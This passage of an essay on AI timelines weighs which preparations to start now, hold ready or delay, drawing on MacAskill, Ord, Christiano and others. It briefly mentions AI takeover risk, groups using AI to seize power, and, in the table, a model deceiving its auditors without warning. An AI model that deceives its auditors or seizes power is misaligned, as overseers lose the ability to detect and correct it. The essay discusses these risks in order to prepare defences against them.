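AI may shorten some of these times, for example by drafting laws or testing security, but it will do less to shorten the parts that depend on people. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration in technology to a world in which technology advances as usual but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Smaller accelerations matter too. If the pace of AI progress doubles, AI will advance as much during a three-month staff move as it previously did in six months.

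### The case for committing early

Sarma and colleagues concede that much of their agenda would come too late on the shortest timelines. They publish all of it anyway, partly because timelines are uncertain and partly because doing unnecessary forecasting work would be far less harmful than neglecting work that was needed. If they are right, waiting does the most harm to the projects that take longest, and each month of delay means more of the agenda would be finished too late to help.

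MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave some of the slow work to later AI. Searching by hand for new drugs today will achieve little if AI soon does it far better, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, beyond having a few experts in it. They argue for early commitment where the chance to act would disappear before later AI could help.

One risk is a human power grab, in which a group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or a company before anyone has superintelligence. Nobody else could then use superintelligence to restore the old balance of power, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this risk probably comes earlier than an AI takeover, since an AI could take over more easily with help from people who already have power.

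Agreements between rivals also need to be made early. Suppose the United States and China each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Both would then gain from promising now to share, whoever wins. A trigger that fires only once there is a clear leader would be too late, because the other side would have lost its bargaining power.

Machine-learning researchers can also influence AI companies by refusing to work for those that cross agreed red lines, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest they organise to do this. They would have to organise before AI automates their research, because most of their influence will vanish once it does.

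MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that many preparations waste few resources if they turn out to be unnecessary, and compare them to buying home insurance before the smoke appears. This is more convincing for if-then commitments, which impose little burden until the condition is met, than for rebuilding a company's security, which slows research from the first day. Sarma and colleagues add that badly designed early rules can favour large companies over start-ups, restrict open-source work and obstruct defensive uses of AI. Planners may underestimate this harm because nobody can count the research that such rules prevented.

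Christiano's proposal would instead lengthen the warning, giving slow measures time to work. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they have secured their weights and research secrets. If China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. The pause would have to cover most of the industry to add much time. Anthropic's six-week delay, which leaves smaller-scale research running, will probably gain only days.

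### The case against betting everything on speed

Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should hold a wide distribution over AI timelines rather than a short or long timeline. Experts who have seen the same evidence still disagree, and many of them have wide distributions. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then and a 10% chance that it would come after 2050. He gave 28% to the present US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later ones. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three years to 100.

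The November forecasts moved a lot of probability towards 2027, so parts of this picture are out of date, but Ord's method still applies. A planner should ask how much of the probability falls after a project ends, instead of comparing the project with a single date.

He does this for a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have much effect. He gave transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book kept 80% of its expected value. It would be a better choice than a quick project if it would be worth more than 1.25 times as much given enough time. For someone who gives transformative AI a 65% chance of arriving before the book takes effect, it would have to be worth almost three times as much, and at 90% it would have to be worth ten times as much. Short timelines therefore rule out fewer slow projects than people might expect, because the best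 ones can be worth many times as much as the alternatives.

Ord uses two examples he knows well. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which now has more than 10,000 members who have promised to give part of their income to charity. Ten years ago one researcher was trying to start the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Both are successes, and Ord does not include the many movements and fields that never grew. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

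Ord also thinks that people already working on AI risk may have moved from hedging against early AI to betting on it. They risk wasting work, and if a year widely reported as the date of a transformation passes without one, critics may also dismiss everyone who mentioned it. He expects some of this in 2027.

MacAskill and Mia Taylor reach a more mixed conclusion in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. On short timelines, the problem is more neglected and the risk of takeover is higher, so each person can reduce that risk more. On longer timelines, people have more time to build up money, staff and knowledge. Effective altruism has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued, its resources would be two to six times their 2027 level by 2035, and about six to 55 times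 by 2045. These figures overstate the advantage of longer timelines, because few movements grow 55-fold and other people will be doing more by then.

The value of avoiding a takeover also depends on how good the future would otherwise be. MacAskill and Taylor estimated this separately. Taylor's figure for 2035 was 1.29 times the 2027 figure, and MacAskill's was 1.54 times. Short timelines do worse mainly because a few people are more likely to seize power, and very long ones because authoritarian countries may have more influence. Taylor's estimates of the chance of a near-best future were three to five times MacAskill's. MacAskill and Taylor warn that estimating on another day could change the ranking.

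As a rough rule, these ratios mean that a funder able to reduce takeover risk equally in both worlds should still plan for 2027 if it thinks that date is more than 1.3 to 1.5 times as likely as 2035. For many people, the November forecasts favour 2027. But MacAskill and Taylor doubt that funders could usefully spend most of their money by then. They advise researchers and policy specialists who can start at once to concentrate on short timelines, and funders to plan for dates closer to 2035. People trying to improve the future in other ways, for example by preventing coups, should look further ahead still.

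Erdil and Kokotajlo's disagreement matters more for some choices than for others. In the example of two agendas and two worlds, starting with the short-timeline agenda was better if the chance of a fast world was above 10%, or above about 44% when the slow agenda needed years of early work. Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% or more are both well above 10%, but they fall on opposite sides of 44%. A funder that cannot decide between them could leave the question open for most of its grants and concentrate on whether to fund fields, movements and treaties now.

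### What to start, what to hold ready and what to leave

The table applies the warning-time condition to the main actions. The judgements are approximate, and someone who expects ten years of warning would move several actions down the list.

| Action | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights and research secrets | Start now | The work probably takes longer than the warning, and nobody can take back a stolen model |
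| Limit and monitor what AI can do inside companies | Start now | If a model deceives its auditors, there may be no warning |
| Give governments legal power to see evidence and order a halt | Start now | Legislatures are slow, and a halt needs this power in place |
| Build the means to verify a joint pause | Start now | Both the technology and the diplomacy take years |
| Agree to share power after superintelligence | Start now | The winner has no reason to agree later |
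| Found research fields and train students | Start now, with part of the budget | The work may finish too late, but a late start loses years of growth |
| Pause training or delay internal use of a new model | Hold ready | It is quick to carry out but costly if unnecessary |
| Move staff and money to urgent safety work | Hold ready | It takes months, and preparation can shorten that |
| Call in outside experts | Hold ready | It is quick only if they already have contracts and clearances |
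| Pay extra support to displaced workers | Wait for evidence | Wages and employment show when people need it, if the administration already exists |
| Write detailed rules for particular kinds of model | Wait for evidence | The technology may change before the rules take effect |
| Search by hand for new drugs | Leave to later AI | AI will probably do it much better |

The actions to start now compete for the same people, so planners must decide which come first. Sarma and colleagues would begin with whatever planners can finish quickly, whereas the warning-time condition puts the slowest measures first because they lose most from delay. Planners can partly satisfy both by dividing a slow measure into stages that are each useful. A company rebuilding its security could restrict access to its most valuable research secrets in the first month, add monitoring of its own staff and models over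 the next few, and leave new hardware until last. If the takeover comes after six months, the company will at least have made theft harder.

Treaties are harder to split into stages, because an unfinished agreement binds nobody. Governments can still do some of the early work separately, such as testing verification methods in their own data centres and keeping a channel open for discussing accidents. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on one step that needs no negotiation, which is to stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary.

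Keeping a response ready also takes work. Staff who trained for an emergency two years ago may have left, and the safety project they were going to join may no longer exist. Once or twice a year, a company could run a drill that treats an invented measurement as real and records how long it takes to confirm the result, reach a decision and get people working on the new task. If the drill takes nine months and the plan assumed seven, the company has to set its trigger earlier or prepare more of the response in advance.
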